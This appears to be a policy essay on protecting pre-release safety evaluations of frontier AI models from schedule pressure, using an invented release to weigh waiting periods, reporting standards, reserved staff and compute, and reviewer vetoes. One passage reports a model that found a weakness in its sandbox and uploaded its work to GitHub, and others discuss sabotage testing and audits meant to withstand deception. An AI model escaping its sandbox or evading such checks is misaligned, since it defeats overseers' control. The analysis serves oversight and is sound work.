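Most of the stops at OpenAI and Anthropic followed an incident or a bad test result. A rule that protects the evaluators in the invented release has to apply without either. It could apply when the late checkpoint cuts the evaluation from 10 days to 6, when the manager moves 2 of the 4 evaluators, when the status report leaves out the missing tests, or when the release passes the gate anyway.

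### A minimum number of days

The best-known figure for evaluation time is 20 business days. miclchen quotes it from an appendix to the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which describes at least that long as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations, more narrowly describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. Neither statement is an absolute requirement.

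Suppose the developer in the example gave its own evaluators 20 working days. If the checkpoint arrived at the end of day 26, the tests would run until day 46 and the release would move to day 49. Even if the checkpoint arrived on time, the release would come on day 43, 8 days later than planned. The evaluation would now be on the critical path, which managers usually look at first.

But a fixed period gives the manager no reason to keep all 4 evaluators. Two people can do 40 person-days of work in 20 days, so the manager could move the other 2 permanently without losing any tests. If the manager moved 3, the last evaluator would do only 20 of the 40 person-days, and the developer would still meet the minimum period. A developer that wants to protect the work has to count person-days as well as calendar days.

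Longer windows also take more of the developer's staff time, because staff have to oversee the outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to save time on negotiating terms. They also suggest giving evaluators basic access for a minor update and much deeper access for a large jump in capabilities. The minimum evaluation period could also depend on the size of the change, although developers would then have a reason to call a large change minor.

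### A wait before staff can use the model

A minimum period before release doesn't restrict earlier use inside the company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed that staff use a new checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so the auditor can tell if the developer later substitutes another version. The wait would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because more capable models can have faults that take longer to appear.

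The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed its model wasn't covered would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could let staff use one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

Such a wait removes much of the reward for rushing. If researchers can't use the model until day 10, they gain nothing when the evaluators stop on day 6. But ten calendar days include only 6 to 8 working days, and the evaluators in the invented release planned for 10 working days.

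Amodei's November essay proposes a narrower wait, during which developers couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the essay's two lengths, 60 to 90 days as an initial legal requirement and 14 days that Anthropic is adopting voluntarily as an experiment. Evaluators would get 10 working days in a 14-day wait, half the EU figure. Anthropic's promise covers only research on future models, so its engineers could still integrate the new model into products during the wait.

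Critics have mostly asked how far these waits would slow AI progress. Häggström multiplies 14 days by six generations of models, gets 84 days and considers this hopelessly inadequate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back.

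In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60- to 90-day wait would delay it by about two months. He calls the second estimate highly uncertain and would prefer a longer wait. For a developer that only wants to protect its evaluations, these delays are a drawback, though 14 days looks like a fairly small one. Its researchers go without the newest model for two weeks but can keep working with the previous one.

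### Three objections to waiting

The model may change during the wait. annawang would let training continue, because blocking it would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Better training methods would also accumulate in the meantime and could produce a sudden jump later. But if training continues, each new checkpoint needs its own wait, and the evaluators have to divide their time:

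person-days per checkpoint = number of evaluators × working days between checkpoints

With 4 evaluators and a new checkpoint every 5 working days, each checkpoint gets 20 person-days, half of what the example's evaluation needs. Lengthening the wait from 10 days to 90 would not increase that. The evaluators could test one representative checkpoint fully and check the others for differences, but then somebody has to decide which checkpoints are similar enough to the representative one.

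Releases may also slip, but delaying only public access has drawbacks besides lost sales. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that it widens the gap between the models staff use and the models everyone else can study. The post dates the first internal use of Claude Mythos to February 24, 2026, and notes that the public still didn't have the model four months later. It supports delaying public release only if developers also slow development and internal use.

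In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes requiring developers to offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. This would reverse the usual order. Public use could reveal faults that a small group of testers would miss, but the rule could also increase the pressure on pre-release evaluation, because the 90-day wait wouldn't start until the model was public.

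Finally, a waiting period can pass without any testing, and an auditor can confirm from the filing only when the wait began. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the abstract of a talk by two Netflix engineers, describes a similar problem with blanket freezes on software changes. Bugs go unfixed, security patches wait, and all the delayed changes arrive together when the freeze ends. The engineers call the result an illusion of safety. annawang's emergency exception would help with urgent patches, but only a list of required tests would address idle time.

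Some faults take time to appear. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a long-running model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its work to the code-sharing site GitHub. Earlier models had given up. A half-hour test would not have revealed this difference.

### Reporting how long the safety team had

Disclosure can make a developer explain why evaluators had so little time, even though it doesn't give them more. The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues includes an item on how long the relevant teams had to interpret test results before deployment. A report earns half a point for any statement about the time and a full point for a rough figure, such as a range of dates or a number of full-time staff days.

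In the STREAM standard's model answer, the tests ended on December 23, the team reviewed the results from January 1 to January 15, and the developer released the model on January 25. McCaslin and colleagues regard a review of a few hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management. They also think a report must meet all 28 STREAM criteria to allow independent scrutiny, so a good total score wouldn't excuse leaving out the review time.

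This item wouldn't reveal the transfer in the invented release, because the developer shortened only the testing. The reviewers have 3 days to consider the results whether 4 evaluators ran the tests or 2 did. Other parts of STREAM come closer to revealing it. Its reporting template has a space for developers to state whether they used the full set of test questions and, if not, how they chose the subset. An example of good reporting on elicitation gives the size of the team and the time it spent (6 researchers for 8 weeks). Readers would also need the original plan to see that a developer had meant to do more.

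The reporting takes little work, since developers already have the dates. Developers may need to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing those details to an independent body that can vouch for them. The first version of their reporting standard covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks, although they think it would be fairly easy to extend to hacking.

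A developer could still make the time look longer than it was. STREAM lets the developer choose which team is "relevant", so the developer could report, for example, the two weeks its policy staff had instead of the two days its evaluators had. The developer could also count days when the team was busy with another model. Full-time staff days are harder to inflate than a range of dates.

### Reserving staff

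A developer can prevent the transfer itself by reserving the 4 evaluators for the safety evaluation. They would then lose only the 16 person-days caused by the late checkpoint. Product integration would be short of people instead, so the developer would have to drop features or delay the release. The main advantage of this rule is that customers would notice either change.

A good rule would allow a loan of reserved evaluators if the revised schedule still has room for all 40 person-days and someone who isn't responsible for the release date agrees in writing. This would be better than a complete ban, which would rule out useful loans such as the two-day loan that brings the example's release forward by a day. Between releases, the reserved evaluators could build tests for the next model.

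If the rule counts only people, a manager can keep 4 people on the team but fill their days with integration meetings, or replace experienced evaluators with new ones. Counting person-days spent on the planned tests would reveal the time lost to meetings but not the loss of experience. The EU code leaves more room for judgment. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a duty to assign responsibility for oversight and ensure adequate resources, but gives no number of staff. A developer could turn this duty into a figure in its own safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has sections on evaluation resources and their allocation where such a figure could go.

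### Reserving computing power

Chip use is easier to measure than people's attention. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log all their computing work and publish a breakdown every two weeks, which an outside auditor would check. In the paper's illustrative breakdown, research that makes models more capable takes 64% of compute and other research takes 4%. The developer would also describe about 30 projects from the "other research" category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used.

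Dean and Larsen want to slow capabilities research, but the same logs could also show whether evaluators got the chips they had planned to use. The published totals probably wouldn't show this, because evaluations share a category with internal coding agents and some training work. To show it, the developer would need to report planned and actual compute separately for each model's evaluation.

The obvious way around such a rule is to label capabilities research as safety work. Dean and Larsen warn that such mislabeling can happen without deliberate deception. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% for other research.

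A cap on capabilities research also doesn't reserve any compute for evaluators. When Dean and Larsen's hypothetical developer cuts that research to 20% of its compute, 51% goes to serving customers. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine a cap with a rule that developers use only older models for AI research. That might slow development more than either rule alone, but evaluators would still need their own share of compute. That share should be set for a short period, such as the two weeks before a gate, because a developer can meet an annual target and still leave its evaluators short of chips just before a launch.

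### Testing earlier and moving the release date

Evaluators can make up for a late checkpoint by doing some of the work before it arrives. If *n* evaluators will have *t* days with the final version, then

early work needed = 40 − *n* × *t*

If all 4 evaluators have 6 days, they need to finish 16 person-days of work early, or 40% of the plan. If 2 of them leave on day 27, the figure rises to 28 person-days, or 70%. They can set up and debug their tools and run the first tests on an earlier checkpoint. If repeating some tests on the final version takes 4 extra person-days, the full team's early work rises from 16 person-days to 20.

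METR also favors earlier evaluations and wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before they train it. Evaluators could then start building harder tests before they had the model.

A delay before training can give them time for this too. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei had revealed such a delay at Anthropic. According to Lifland, the company delayed a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training) by 6 weeks while other research continued. Such a delay doesn't give evaluators more time with the finished checkpoint.

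Early testing becomes a loophole if the developer relies on old results for a model that has changed a great deal. A release date that moves with the checkpoint is harder to abuse. In the invented release, the longer chain after the checkpoint takes 15 days, so

earliest release = day the checkpoint arrives + 15

If the checkpoint arrives on day 26, the release moves to day 41, and the manager has no shortage to make up. The developer loses 6 days of sales and may disappoint customers. It can avoid disappointing them by announcing a date only after the safety review is over.

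The post-training team could get around this rule by calling an unfinished version final on day 20 and changing it afterward. Filing a hash, as annawang proposes, would expose the change. But if every change restarted the 15 days, engineers might put off small repairs, including ones that make the model safer. The developer therefore needs a written rule for which changes require new tests, and the evaluators should apply it.

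### Treating unfinished tests as failed

A gate can also require developers to assume the more worrying result for any test they skip. In a test of dangerous skills, this means assuming that the model would have succeeded at the skipped tasks. This rule would have changed little when Anthropic skipped a few Cybench problems with Claude Opus 4.6, because the model had solved the rest. But a developer that skipped every test of biological weapons knowledge would have to use the safeguards meant for a model past the threshold.

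Counting missing runs as failures gives absurd results for rare behavior. The model in the example would get a sabotage rate of 70% because 210 of its sabotage runs are missing. It makes more sense to set the required evidence in advance. If the gate requires a 95% upper bound of 1% or lower, 90 clean runs aren't enough, because they give a bound of 3.3%.

This rule gives the manager a reason to finish the tests, because unfinished tests now delay the launch. It also means a broken test tool can delay a harmless model or burden its users with unnecessary safeguards. The developer could reduce both problems by letting evaluators substitute an equally demanding test and explain why.

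The easiest way to game the rule is to plan fewer tests. STREAM partly addresses this by giving full credit only if a developer states whether it registered in advance which results would change its conclusion. In the standard's example, the developer shares these conditions with UK AISI and CAISI before testing. A developer could register its list of tests, number of runs and planned person-days in the same way. Evaluators could still change the plan after seeing the model, but they would record each change with a date and a name.

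### A reviewer who can stop the release

All of these rules depend on someone willing to enforce them. Developers' chief executives currently have a leading role in release decisions, and most outside reviewers can only comment. A developer could quickly appoint a reviewer from another part of the company. That reviewer would already have access to confidential material but would still work for the same chief executive.

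*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits by independent bodies with deep access to private information. It defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of a system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A time-limited audit would have a deadline, so a late checkpoint could also leave the auditor with less time. Continuous checks would avoid much of that problem but would cost more and require the developer to share more.

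Amodei wants legislation to require testing and auditing. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei also says the government should be able to block releases, internal use and training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects disputes over how to use it, because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

A narrower veto would avoid some of these disputes. The reviewer would decide only whether the developer had finished the tests it registered, not whether the model was safe. In the invented release, there would be little disagreement over 12 person-days out of 40. The narrower veto wouldn't fix a poor plan, so someone would still have to judge the plan before testing began.

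Developers could weaken the arrangement by choosing a friendly reviewer or by waiting too long to look for one. The EU code requires independent external evaluations, but *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, describes two exemptions. One applies if the model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies, and the other applies if the developer can't appoint a qualified evaluator. A developer that started looking a week before launch might truthfully report that no evaluator was available and so qualify for the second exemption.

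Reviewers also need to see the gap, which was easy to miss in the papers that TSB's board received.

### A one-page status report

The developer in the invented release could put the necessary facts on one page. This version describes the evaluation at the end of day 32, with invented details for the dropped tests:

| Item | Original plan | Position on day 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the evaluation | 40 person-days | 12 person-days |
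| Time with the checkpoint | 10 days | 6 days |
| Evaluators | 4 | 2 |
| Sabotage runs | 300 | 90, with no sabotage found |
| Checkpoint tested | Version from day 20 | Version from day 26, unchanged since |
| Tests dropped | None | 210 sabotage runs (10 person-days); all expert tests on biological weapons (12); extra elicitation for hacking (6) |
| Who dropped them | – | The lead evaluator, on day 27, after the project manager moved 2 evaluators to integration |
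| Slack before a day-35 release | 2 days | −7 days, if all 4 evaluators resume on day 33 |
| Decision | Release on day 35 | Release refused for day 35; the 2 evaluators return on day 33; new gate on day 42 |

The slack can be calculated from the unfinished work. Four evaluators need 7 days for the remaining 28 person-days, so they finish on day 39, and the safety review ends on day 42. Integration loses 2 people on day 33 with 15 person-days of work left, which its own 3 engineers finish on day 37, before the safety review ends.

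A milestone report for the same day would have one line, "evaluations complete", with a tick beside it. Readers would learn that no test had found anything dangerous, but not that the expert tests on biological weapons hadn't been run, so they would see no reason to question the release on day 35. The longer report shows that a later release would let the team finish, and that returning the evaluators now would allow that release on day 42 instead of day 49.

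They could also make a precautionary designation and rely on safeguards from an earlier model. The page would then need to give the reason for this choice, the evidence for the safeguards and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

The report takes little work to prepare because the lead evaluator already knows most of the figures. If the manager can change the first column from 40 planned person-days to 12 on day 27, the report will show 12 out of 12 and no dropped tests. The developer should therefore copy that column from the registered plan, and the reviewer outside the launch team should check the second column against staff time records and test logs.
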